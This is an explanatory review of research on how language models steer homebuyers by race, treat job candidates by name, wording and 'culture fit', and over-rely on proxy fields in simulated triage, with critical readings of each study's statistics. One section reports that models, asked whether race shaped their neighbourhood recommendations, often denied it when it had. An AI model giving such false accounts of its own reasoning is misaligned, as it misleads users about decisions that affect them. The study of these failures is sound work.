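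In *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*, Liu, So and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-4's answers to 168,000 prompts about renting and buying homes in the ten largest US cities where minorities make up most of the population. They found that the model steered people by race and directed minority home-seekers to areas with fewer opportunities. Its recommendations for people who didn't state a race most resembled those for white people, a pattern the researchers call "default whiteness".

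Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, extended this to seven models and asked what happens when buyers also say what they want. Their prompts told each model to act as an estate agent and suggest five "suitable" zip codes (US postcodes) for a homebuyer moving to Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. The buyer was Black, Hispanic, white or of unstated race. There were three levels of context:

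- **Race only.** The prompt gave the buyer's race, if any, and nothing about what they wanted.
- **Preferences.** The prompt added one of four descriptions. One was of a family with two small children who wanted good schools, nearby parks and "a strong sense of safety and community".
- **Inferred priorities.** The prompt added the same descriptions and told the model to infer two to four likely priorities before recommending anything.

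This produced 20,160 data points, or 2,880 per model. To measure steering, Samad and colleagues calculated how often each zip code appeared among a model's recommendations to buyers of a given race. They then ranked the zip codes by this frequency and by the share of residents of that race, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the two rankings. A ρ of 1 means the rankings match exactly, so the model recommends a zip code more often when that share is larger. A ρ of −1 means the rankings are reversed, and a value near 0 means there is no consistent relationship.

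Seven models and four cities gave each group up to 28 correlations at each level. The table shows how many were statistically significant and whether the recommendations leaned towards or away from areas with more residents of the buyer's race.

| Buyer's race | Race only | Preferences | Inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 towards, 0 away | 6 towards, 2 away | 5 towards, 0 away |
| Hispanic | 5 towards, 1 away | 1 towards, 5 away | 1 towards, 4 away |
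| White | 6 towards, 0 away | 10 towards, 1 away | 10 towards, 0 away |
| Total | 17 towards, 1 away | 17 towards, 8 away | 16 towards, 4 away |

Stating preferences raised the total from 18 to 25, though the Los Angeles count fell from seven to four. Samad and colleagues conclude that models may interpret the same preference differently depending on the buyer's race.

The totals alone are weak evidence for this. Only a ninth of the data comes from the race-only prompts, and smaller samples make weak correlations harder to detect. With 84 tests at each level, chance would also produce about four significant results. More importantly, each correlation describes one group's recommendations without comparing them with those for a buyer of unstated race. If "good schools" led a model to recommend whiter areas to everyone, this would count as steering white buyers towards their own group and Hispanic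 buyers away from theirs. The table partly fits this pattern. In that case, the model would be using a racially skewed stand-in for "good schools", but the buyer's race would not affect its answer.

The clearest evidence that race mattered comes from the Chicago families. When a Black family asked for good schools, parks, safety and community, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended mostly Black zip codes on the South Side. Many of these scored poorly on an opportunity index that combines seven census measures, including income, unemployment and poverty. White and Hispanic families, and families whose race wasn't stated, made the same request and got mainly North Side zip codes with better scores. Because only the stated race differed, a general preference for whiter areas can't explain the result. Outside Houston, a request that emphasised a budget and a 30-minute commute tended not to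 produce steering, perhaps because it left less to interpret.

The usual pattern for Black buyers also reversed in Houston. When buyers stated only their race, Claude recommended zip codes with more Black residents (ρ = 0.55). When they also stated preferences, Claude's correlation was no longer significant, while Llama and Grok recommended zip codes with fewer Black residents (ρ = −0.24 and −0.41). Samad and colleagues suggest that rapid gentrification may have disrupted the associations between race and place there, but they didn't test this. A model that passes an audit in one city could still fail in another.

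Telling models to infer the buyer's priorities first was meant to help, but its effects were uneven. It often weakened the correlations for Black buyers, and in Houston it removed all the significant ones. For white buyers, it sometimes strengthened the correlations. For Hispanic buyers, significant steering disappeared in Chicago, but models still recommended less Hispanic areas in Houston and New York. The instruction's failure as a general remedy isn't surprising, because inferring what someone wants gives a model another opportunity to rely on their race.

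Samad and colleagues call the underlying problem interpretive licence, which they define as "the discretionary space between receiving a preference and translating it into an outcome". On this account, steering arises when a model has to decide what "community" means for this buyer in this city, and associations with the buyer's race influence the decision. Steering is therefore not a fixed property of the model, and vaguer requests leave more room for it. The Chicago result fits this account well, but the researchers recorded the models' stated reasons without analysing them by topic, so it remains unclear whether the models gave "community" a different meaning for Black families or simply associated Black buyers with the South Side.

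### What users hear when they ask

Kantharuban and colleagues tested whether a user's race affected recommendations from seven models from 2024 or earlier, using requests for universities and for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. In some requests, users stated their race. In others, they only implied it, for example by mentioning an organisation associated with a racial group. Both shifted the recommendations towards places with more residents or students of that race, although stating it had a much larger effect. Writing in a dialect associated with a group had little effect.

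The researchers then asked the models whether race had influenced the recommendations. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet said yes to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were 36.5% Black on average, compared with 17.1% when it said no and 12.5% for users who had revealed nothing about their race. The denials were thus more common where the effect was smaller, but still misleading. When users had only implied their race, models acknowledged its influence at most 7.7% of the time.

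The follow-up answer is also a prediction from the text of the conversation, not a record of how the model produced the first list. Some users may want recommendations that take their background into account, but a false denial would keep them from making that choice.

### Newer models and real search tools

Samad and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 2, which developers have since replaced, and they acknowledge that later versions may behave differently. Some evidence suggests that larger models are not automatically better. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, repeated a version of Liu and colleagues' test on 16 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt identified the user as Black or white and asked the model to choose five neighbourhoods from a list of 20.

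Almost every model recommended neighbourhoods with clearly higher opportunity scores to white users. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap was 2.5 points on an index that adds up seven standardised measures, or about a third of a standard deviation per measure. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap grew with each increase in model size, from 0.86 for the smallest model tested to 3.21 for the largest. The trend was less regular in other families. Models that gave less racist answers to a standard attitude questionnaire tended to show larger gaps, so a model's answers about race are a poor guide to its recommendations.

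The closest test of 2026 models, Lo's *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), found almost no differences in how they treated different groups of renters. Lo gave GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 requests from invented renters in New York, each with 120 real listings to choose from. The requests stated a budget, a number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. Lo varied only whether the renter had no name, a white-sounding name, a Black-sounding name or a housing voucher. Only one of 48 comparisons of the quality and cost of the recommendations showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In that comparison, Claude recommended slightly cheaper listings to voucher holders. Another 105 comparisons, covering the income, rents and racial make-up of the surrounding areas, found no significant differences.

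Lo warns that this doesn't rule out steering in open-ended requests, where the model decides where to look. That may partly explain why the results differ, but Jung and colleagues still found large gaps when they gave their models a fixed list. Their prompts stated the user's race and asked for neighbourhoods without giving any criteria, whereas Lo's renters signalled race only through a name and gave requirements that a model could check against each listing. The models were also newer. Any of these differences could account for the contrast, and nobody has yet varied them one at a time. Lo's listings also came mostly from expensive areas with relatively few non-white residents, so steering had less chance to show up.

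There is even less evidence about the tools that home-seekers actually use. Samad and colleagues note that the property site Zillow now works inside ChatGPT, but they tested their models without internet access. Lo describes a large Latin American housing marketplace where a language model reorders the search results. The published evaluation found that this increased scheduled visits by 4.8%, but that figure does not show whether different people see different homes. Lo also planned a small test of ChatGPT with search, Perplexity and the Gemini app, but did not carry it out.

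## What language models read into "the best candidate" and "culture fit"

Recruiters make vague requests of AI systems too. A recruiter who asks for "the best candidate" hasn't said which strengths matter most, and one who asks for "a strong culture fit" hasn't said what the candidate should have in common with current employees. Recruiters used both phrases long before they had AI systems, and what they meant by "fit" is a useful comparison for what models do with the word.

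### What recruiters have meant by "fit"

For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), the sociologist Rivera conducted 120 interviews with people who hired for elite law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and spent nine months inside one firm's recruiting department. More than half of the interviewees called fit the most important criterion at the interview stage, ahead of analytical thinking and communication.

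Management scholars who recommend hiring for fit usually mean a match between a firm's workplace values and an applicant's way of working, such as a preference for teamwork. The recruiters Rivera studied mostly meant that an applicant spent their free time as the recruiters did and would be good company. About four-fifths used some version of the "airplane test", in which interviewers consider whether they would want to be stuck at an airport with the applicant.

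Rivera also gave recruiters fictional résumés. One candidate, Blake, listed lacrosse, squash and rowing. A hiring manager at a "scrappy" law firm rejected him because of these sports, while one at a more upper-class bank picked him because of them. Other recruiters judged fit by comparing applicants with themselves. One attorney said that you "use yourself to measure [fit] because that's all you have to go on".

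These recruiters used hobbies as a proxy for fit, and hobbies such as squash and rowing are probably also a proxy for social class. Rivera studied an unusual group of employers between 2006 and 2008, and could not sit in on the interviews. But she watched one firm discuss its candidates, and saw it drop a man who had done well because a manager found his taste for 18th-century literature and avant-garde film "too intellectual".

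A language model has to infer what "fit" means from the prompt and from associations it learned in training, because it has no hobbies or personal life of its own to compare with a candidate's.

### Adding a company's culture to the prompt

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They used paired tests, comparing two copies of the same résumé that differed only in details, such as names, that suggested the candidate's race and gender.

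Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, ranging from a short reminder about the law to a long warning against favouring any group. In a simple test with little information about the employer, these instructions appeared to work, and the gaps between groups were close to zero.

The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Meta, for example, praises "original thinkers" and "thoughtful risk-takers" on its page. With this text in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumés. For Mistral Small, an open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 11.

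The largest gaps reached 12 percentage points, or 12 extra interviews for one group in every 100 pairs of identical résumés. Every gap favoured Black or female candidates, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Asking the three commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning removed the racial gap. The gap returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. None of the written reasons mentioned race or gender.

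Meta's page also has a section praising diversity, which might have contributed to the gaps. Karvonen and Marks therefore cut that section, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Some phrases that could have a similar effect remained, such as "serve everyone". But text from the software company Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on Meta's wording.

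Another possible explanation is that the added text made the models stricter. In the simple test, the four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, which left few close enough to rejection for a name to change the decision. All four accepted fewer in the realistic test, and Mistral Small's rate fell from 87% to 40%.

Suppose a model gives every Black candidate the same small bonus and interviews everyone who scores above a certain bar. If 2 résumés in 100 are just below the bar, the bonus creates a gap of 2 percentage points in interview rates. If the model raises the bar so that 11 in 100 are just below it, the same bonus creates a gap of 11 points. The preference could therefore have existed all along but been hard to detect when almost everyone passed.

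A candidate's college, like a name, can signal race. Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymised résumés with an added line saying that the candidate was active in a college's alumni network. With Meta's text in the prompt, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly white. The largest gap across this test and one that combined General Motors' text with the top 10% rule was 7.6 points.

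The researchers acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige, region or academic focus. They tried to limit this by choosing four colleges of broadly comparable academic standing, two in Washington, DC, and two in Atlanta. Prestige seems an unlikely explanation, because US rankings usually place Georgetown and Emory higher. Morehouse is also a men's college, so the Atlanta comparison could mix race with sex. The best evidence that race mattered is that the gap shrank when the researchers edited the models' internal representations of race, which they had located using a separate dataset.

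If that is right, the models used college as a proxy for race. The gap shows that college influenced their decisions, but not whether they treated race as evidence of talent, culture fit or something else the employer wanted.

### What earns a candidate points

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) measured how much each part of a freelancer's profile affected a model's rating. They created 10,800 profiles of software developers by combining every option for attributes such as skills, experience, daily rate and name, and paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. For each of the 172,800 pairs, Gemini 2.0 Flash rated how likely the client was to hire the freelancer, from 0 to 10. Because every combination appeared equally often, the researchers could isolate each attribute's average effect.

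The table shows how the score changed when a profile differed in one attribute from a strong reference profile. The reference profile described a man with a European name, a master's degree, and skills and experience that matched the project.

| Difference from the reference profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No history on the freelance platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
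| Daily rate above or below the client's target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Prefers remote work for an on-site project | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| Female European name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Male Arabic name | +0.001 (not significant) |

A sum of weights like these explains 90% of the variation in the scores, so on this task the model behaved much like a scoring formula. By contrast, when GPT-4o-mini ranked places, it gave answers that no single scale could produce.

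Most of the weights are what a client might expect, but the penalty for charging too little is odd. In one justification, the model wrote that a low rate "may indicate limited experience". It apparently used price as a proxy for experience, even though every profile stated the freelancer's experience.

Names had almost no effect on the average score, but they slightly changed how much other traits counted. A man with an Arabic name scored 0.026 points lower than a man with a European name when everything else matched the project. He lost 0.068 points more than the other man for having no platform history, but 0.071 points less for having too little experience. Women lost more points than men for charging too little and fewer for having too little experience.

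Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. That seems too strong for differences of less than a tenth of a point, especially in a dataset large enough to make very small effects statistically significant. But small differences could still decide between similar candidates. Demographic attributes had more influence when the researchers asked the model to rank three profiles side by side than when it scored profiles individually.

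A written profile also leaves out how candidates present themselves, which Rivera's recruiters often counted towards fit. For *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded video interviews with 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland. They transcribed the answers and replaced names, places and organisations with neutral labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then rated the candidates from 1 to 5 on statements such as whether a recruiter would see them as "top-notch". The prompt didn't specify a job, so the models had to interpret "top-notch" without reference to a particular role.

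Both models rated the Indian candidates lower than the UK candidates on hireability, overall impression and storytelling. GPT-4o's median scores on these measures ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian candidates and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK candidates. The gap in hireability was still 0.44 points after the researchers controlled for features such as sentence length, readability and variety of vocabulary. In a separate test, putting different names into 50 of the Indian transcripts to suggest a different gender, region or caste made no reliable difference to GPT-4o's scores.

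The gap between the countries therefore came from what the candidates said or how they said it. This doesn't show that the models penalised an Indian style of speaking, because the UK candidates may have given better answers. Half of the UK group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to describe, whereas all the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23. No human recruiters scored the interviews for comparison.

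### How the wording of an advert changes the scores

An employer's wording can change how a model treats identical candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote two adverts for each of 20 jobs. One emphasised equal opportunity, and the other used language adapted from Rivera's findings, such as a preference for someone who would blend into a "tight-knit" team or enjoy "golf-and-dinner" networking.

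Six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The prompt gave the candidate's race and said that no other background was available. The table shows the average scores.

| Candidate's race | Inclusive advert | Culture-fit advert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
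| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a "cultural fit" penalty for non-white candidates, whose scores did fall further than those of white candidates. But non-white candidates' scores started higher and finished slightly above white candidates' scores. On average, then, the culture-fit adverts mostly removed an advantage that non-white candidates had with the inclusive adverts. Mistral was an exception, scoring non-white candidates 1.27 points below white candidates with the culture-fit adverts.

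The models were recommending jobs to candidates, not candidates to employers. A low score might therefore reflect a prediction that a Black candidate would be unhappy at the firm, and could be reasonable advice. Some of the inclusive adverts also explicitly welcomed candidates of colour, which was a reason to recommend those jobs to them. Without a neutral advert for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the culture-fit language.

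The same study found a similar pattern for gender. Half of another set of adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and the other half used words such as "supportive". Women averaged 7.53 with the supportive adverts and 6.72 with the competitive ones, while men averaged 7.11 and 6.85. Women therefore scored 0.42 points higher than men with the supportive adverts and 0.13 points lower with the competitive ones. The job titles also differed between the two halves, but when the models saw only the descriptions, women still scored 0.69 points lower with the competitive adverts than with the supportive ones.

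Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that these effects would probably be smaller with full résumés. The candidates differed only in race or gender, so a model had no other basis for judging how well each one fit the job.

### Why studies disagree about who benefits

Older research found that AI screening favoured white men. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, written for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) summarise their earlier experiment. They added different names to 554 résumés and checked which best matched real job descriptions. White-sounding names had the advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black-sounding names in 8.6%. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%.

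Wilson and Caliskan used embedding models, as in the admissions experiment, and selected the résumés whose embeddings were most similar to that of the job description. They didn't ask any model to choose whom to interview. To reflect the US population, they chose white names that were about five and a half times as common as the Black names in the text they used to measure frequency. Name frequency could therefore explain some of the difference.

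A model's release date also matters. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call back candidates for real entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically white. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among large US employers.

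None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of these results are not significant after correction for multiple testing. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

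Gao and colleagues suggest that developers changed the training that follows a model's initial training on text, first overcorrecting and then moving closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a single model from 2023 is weak evidence of what models were like that year. GPT-3.5 had also received this later training, so the explanation would have to be a change in the training's content.

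A model's age can't fully explain which groups it favours, because the same model can favour different groups in different tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no average gender gap when Hoffmann and colleagues asked it about software developers. When they repeated the experiment with freelancers who write web content for search engines, it scored women lower than men, even though most freelancers in that field are women.

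A study's conclusion about which gender a model favours can also depend on whether the model is asked about hiring or pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé and rated her as more qualified, but recommended paying her less. Some models suggested paying her about 89 cents for every dollar offered to a man.

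| Study | Models | Task | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Match résumés to job descriptions | White and male names |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Call back or reject | White and male names |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 models from 2024 to 2026 | Call back or reject | Black and female names, or neither |
| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025 | Interview or reject, with company details | Black and female candidates |
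| Hoffmann and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Score freelancers from 0 to 10 | Neither gender among developers, men among web writers |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Six small open-weight models | Recommend a job to a candidate | Depends on the advert and the model |
| Rao and colleagues | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Score interview transcripts | UK candidates over Indian candidates |

Some of these results are compatible. Rao and colleagues compared different people's answers, while most of the other studies compared identical qualifications under different names or labels. A model could favour Black-sounding names on a résumé and still give low scores to candidates whose way of speaking is less common in its training data, which an employer that tested only names would miss.

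### Is it the vague word or the added text?

The gaps grew when Karvonen and Marks added culture text or asked for the top 10%, but vague criteria may not be the cause. The culture text came with a company name and, in some prompts, a location, and it made the prompt much longer. The top 10% rule is vague about what makes a candidate good, but it also makes the model reject more people. Any of these changes could have widened the gaps.

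An experiment could separate them by varying the criterion and the company text independently. Half of the prompts would use the criterion "fits our culture", and the other half would use a defined requirement, such as two years of work in a team whose members review each other's code. Within each half, some prompts would include the company's culture text and others an equally long passage on an irrelevant topic, such as parking and office hours. All prompts would use the same résumés.

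Let *G*(*c*, *t*) be the gap in interview rates between two groups with criterion *c* and text *t*. The effect of vagueness for a given text is then

*V*(*t*) = *G*(vague, *t*) − *G*(defined, *t*).

If the gap is 9 points with the vague criterion and 2 with the defined one, whichever text the prompt includes, then *V* is 7 points for both texts and vagueness is the likely cause. If the gap is instead 9 points with the culture text and 2 with the parking text, whichever criterion the prompt uses, then *V* is zero and the culture text is the cause. If all four versions produce a gap of 9 points but a short prompt with no company text produces almost none, any long addition may be enough to cause the gap.

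The model would also have to choose the same number of candidates in every version, say 20 out of 100. Otherwise, a defined criterion that nearly everyone met could make the gap disappear just because the model chose almost everyone. The researchers would need several wordings of each criterion, because a single pair of phrases could differ in more than vagueness.

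## How much weight a proxy deserves, and how much models give it

When a model's answer changes with a candidate's name or an applicant's postcode, that detail had some influence. It is harder to tell whether it had too much, because a field that correlates with group membership may also help predict the quality the user asked for.

In the earlier tenant example, zone stopped helping to predict late payment once the file recorded whether each applicant's income was stable. An audit that only checks whether changing an applicant's zone changes the decision would report the same finding with or without the income data.

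In a purely statistical sense, reliance on a proxy is justified when the proxy's effect on decisions matches what it adds to the prediction, given everything else in the file. A larger effect means too much reliance, and a smaller one means too little.

Economists distinguish taste-based discrimination, where an employer prefers one group, from statistical discrimination, where an employer uses group membership to fill gaps in what they know about a worker's productivity (*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, 2022). Brunswik's lens model, from psychology, makes a more general distinction between how valid a cue is and how a judge uses it, as *Represented but misread* (2026) explains. Most audits of language models measure only how the model uses a cue.

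### A test with a known answer

In *Proxy Reliance in Large Language Model Decisions Is Uncalibrated to Predictive Evidence*, Wu and Xiao (2026) measured how much weight a proxy deserves and how much models give it. They simulated patients because this requires knowing exactly how each field relates to the outcome, which real records don't reveal.

In the main comparison, each patient has 12 numeric fields. Eight are task fields, which determine how urgently the patient needs treatment. The other four are proxies, whose values shift depending on which of two groups the patient belongs to. The prompt never mentions group membership. Wu and Xiao varied how much of the variation in patients' true risk came from the proxies, from none to about a third.

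The model plays a triage specialist and chooses which of two patients to treat first. In some versions, the prompt also lists 80 earlier patients with their risk scores, so the model can infer which fields matter. The 99 pairs range from near ties to clear differences, and each appears in both orders.

To measure reliance, the researchers pick one patient in each pair as the target and generate the proxy values that patient would have had in each group. The task fields and the patient's individual random variation stay the same. The proxy-specific effect is then

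effect = *P*(model picks target | proxies from group 1) − *P*(model picks target | proxies from group 0).

If the model picks the target 60% of the time with one set of proxies and 40% with the other, the effect is 20 percentage points. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, which helps because models are not fully consistent. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an audit in which a clinical AI agent chose different actions in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs.

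Wu and Xiao compare this effect with two references. The first ranks patients by the true risk formula, and the second is a Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method, fitted to the same 80 examples the model saw. Eighty examples aren't enough to determine the formula exactly, so a careful learner gives an informative proxy slightly less weight than the true formula does. Judging a model only against the true formula would count that caution as a mistake.

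### Reliance hardly followed the evidence

The table shows the effect in percentage points for 12 fields and 80 examples, with proxies that had medical-sounding names such as "inflammation composite". The columns give the weight of the proxies in the true risk formula.

| | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0 | 6.1 | 17.2 | 27.3 |
| Bayesian learner | 0 | 4.0 | 13.1 | 23.2 |
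| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.2 | 22.2 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25.3 | 28.3 | 27.8 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |

The learner ignored the proxies when they were useless, but those proxies still moved the models' choices by 21 to 29 points. From there, the learner's reliance on the proxies rose by 23 points across the table, while the models' reliance changed by at most 5 points.

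DeepSeek's row shows why a changed decision is ambiguous. When the proxies had no weight, its reliance on them was 24.2 points, all of it excess. At the highest weight, its reliance was similar, at 21.2 points, but this was close to warranted, only 2 points below the learner and 6 below the true rule.

The exact figures depend on how the model is tested. Using a later DeepSeek release, Wu and Xiao sampled every prompt 20 times with more randomness in the answers, and the two effects fell to 16.7 and 16.3 points. The first is still clearly too high, but the second is about 7 points too low. DeepSeek also often changed its choice when the two patients were presented in the opposite order. Among pairs where its choice stayed the same, the 24.2-point effect shrank to 2.7, so the excess came almost entirely from decisions that changed with the order. The other models' effects shrank much less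 with the same restriction, typically by 6 to 8 points.

To summarise the whole pattern, the researchers fitted a line for each model:

model's effect = *α* + *γ* × learner's effect.

A model that adjusted fully to the evidence would have a slope *γ* of 1, and one that ignored it would have a slope of 0. Across the four models and two sets of field names, the slopes ranged from −0.08 to 0.15. The pooled slope was 0.05, so when the learner's reliance rose by 10 points, a model's reliance typically rose by half a point. DeepSeek and Qwen showed the same pattern in two newly simulated populations.

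GPT-5.6 Terra did somewhat better when Wu and Xiao measured it twice more. Its average slope was 0.28 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.53), so it probably does respond to the evidence, but far too weakly.

A flat slope can also mislead if a model starts so high that it has no room to rise. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (Jenkins, 2026) raises a version of this problem for AI forecasters. That problem doesn't seem to explain the result here, since Sonnet's effect reached 34 points in another condition. In that condition, each proxy had a 0.4 correlation with the risk scores in the examples, but the task fields accounted for nearly all of it, and the learner's reliance was 1 point. Sonnet apparently responded to the raw correlation without allowing for the other fields, which is like penalising tenants for their zone when their income is on file. But it didn't do this consistently, since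 its reliance hardly changed in the main comparison when the raw correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.49.

### What the models responded to instead

The models gave weight to useless proxies partly because they treated high numbers as a sign of illness. Wu and Xiao divided each of these proxies into four bands and displayed them either as "level 1" to "level 4" or as arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions contain the same information, but only the numbered levels suggest that higher is worse.

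With 80 examples, Sonnet's effect was 8.6 points for the levels and −1.5 (indistinguishable from zero) for the codes. The levels also had a larger effect than the codes for Qwen (26.8 against 10.1) and GPT (7.3 against 2.0). DeepSeek's difference of 5.6 points could be chance. The test used only useless proxies, so it doesn't show that codes are a remedy. Models might ignore a coded field just as readily when it matters.

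Other research suggests that models are generally poor at learning a numerical rule from examples in a prompt. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini examples of a simple rule with ten inputs. Renaming the inputs from "X0" and "X1" to "First_Variable" and "Second_Variable" changed its average error by as much as 82%, and 500 examples worked little better than 10. The excess reliance in Wu and Xiao's main comparison may therefore have nothing to do with attitudes to a group, since the prompt did not show that the field called "inflammation composite" was linked to a group. A general weakness in weighing evidence would still harm whichever group has the higher proxy values.

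Field names also affected the results. The researchers replaced the medical names with social ones, such as "community health index" and "occupation exposure score", and kept the numbers the same. The table again shows effects for useless proxies, so the warranted effect is zero in every case.

| Model | Medical names, no examples | Social names, no examples | Social names, 80 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
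| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7 | −1.0 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22.7 | 7.6 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 20.2 | 11.1 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.2 | 15.7 | 17.2 |

Social names lowered every model's reliance on the proxies when there were no examples, and removed it in Sonnet. Adding examples undid most of that protection. Misleading examples can't fully explain this, because Sonnet's effect was still 15.7 points when Wu and Xiao adjusted the examples so that the proxies had exactly zero correlation with risk.

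Lower reliance on a proxy isn't always better. When the proxies carried information and the true rule warranted an effect of 10.1 points, Sonnet's effect under social names and without examples was −0.5. Sonnet relied on the proxies too little, but an audit that checked only for bias would have passed it. In the same condition, Qwen's effect was about right at 11.6 points, and DeepSeek's was too high at 16.2.

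The no-example results are weaker evidence of poor reasoning than they appear. The prompt described higher values as indicating greater severity and gave the model no way to discover that some fields were useless, so relying on "inflammation composite" was a sensible reading of the instructions. That reliance is much harder to excuse with 80 examples. The learner picked the wrong patient in only 2% of pairs, so the examples contained enough information to correct an initial mistake about which fields mattered.

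Models may avoid social fields because they fall back on treating everyone alike. Equal treatment is sometimes a mistake, and *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models can recognise relevant group differences but fall back on the simpler rule of equal treatment when they also have to make a decision. Asking them to identify the differences before deciding improved results across ten models. Nobody has tested whether this fallback explains the effect of Wu and Xiao's social names.

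Another study found that models disapprove of some inferences they make themselves. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, described a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and revealed that one of them had recently performed surgery. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the correct probabilities for who was the doctor, but condemned a hypothetical person who had reasoned the same way. The probability task was easy because the models almost always assumed that nurses never perform surgery, which meant that the person who had performed it was almost certainly the doctor.

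In an early version of the test with six fields, Wu and Xiao gave Sonnet the scoring formula and its weights instead of a vague request to decide who should go first. The proxy effect fell to exactly zero, and renaming the fields no longer made any difference.

### Who pays the hospital bill

Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on records of real diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. The model chose which of two discharged patients should receive a follow-up call first. The prompt again included 80 examples. It gave nine task fields, such as the number of medications and earlier emergency visits, and two possible proxies, the patient's payer and the source of their admission. The researchers set the rule that produced the risk scores.

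Replacing a patient's two proxy values with ones drawn to fit the other group moved Sonnet's choices by only 0.17 points across 1,200 pairs, with an interval that included zero. This is weak evidence that the rule gave the proxies no weight, because the replacement rarely made a meaningful change to the payer field. In 1,158 of the pairs, it didn't change whether the patient was on Medicaid or paying for themselves.

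A second experiment always changed the payer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. The rule now gave extra risk to patients who were on Medicaid or paying for themselves, so giving the payer some weight was justified. The effect of the change was 10.4 points under the true rule, 11.3 for the learner and 40.3 for Sonnet.

The model was right to use the field but gave it about four times the weight it deserved. The word "Medicaid" may carry associations with poverty and poor health that go well beyond the 80 examples, but this experiment can't confirm that. The experiment covers only one model and one pair of payers, and the first experiment shows that a test can easily miss such an effect.

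### Why accuracy did not reveal the error

Accuracy measures how often a model picks the right patient, whatever the reason. With social names and no examples, all four models picked the wrong patient in 30% to 32% of pairs when the proxies were useless, so a hospital comparing them on accuracy would have seen almost no difference. But their reliance on those proxies ranged from −1.0 to 15.7 points.

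Accuracy can improve while a model's behaviour stays the same, because giving the proxies more weight in the true formula changes which patient is the right answer. Qwen's error rate fell from 37.9% to 22.7% as the proxies gained weight, but most of this improvement did not require learning. Wu and Xiao took the choices Qwen made when the proxies were useless and scored them against the correct answers for the highest weight. Rescoring these unchanged choices accounted for 12.1 of the 15.2 points of improvement.

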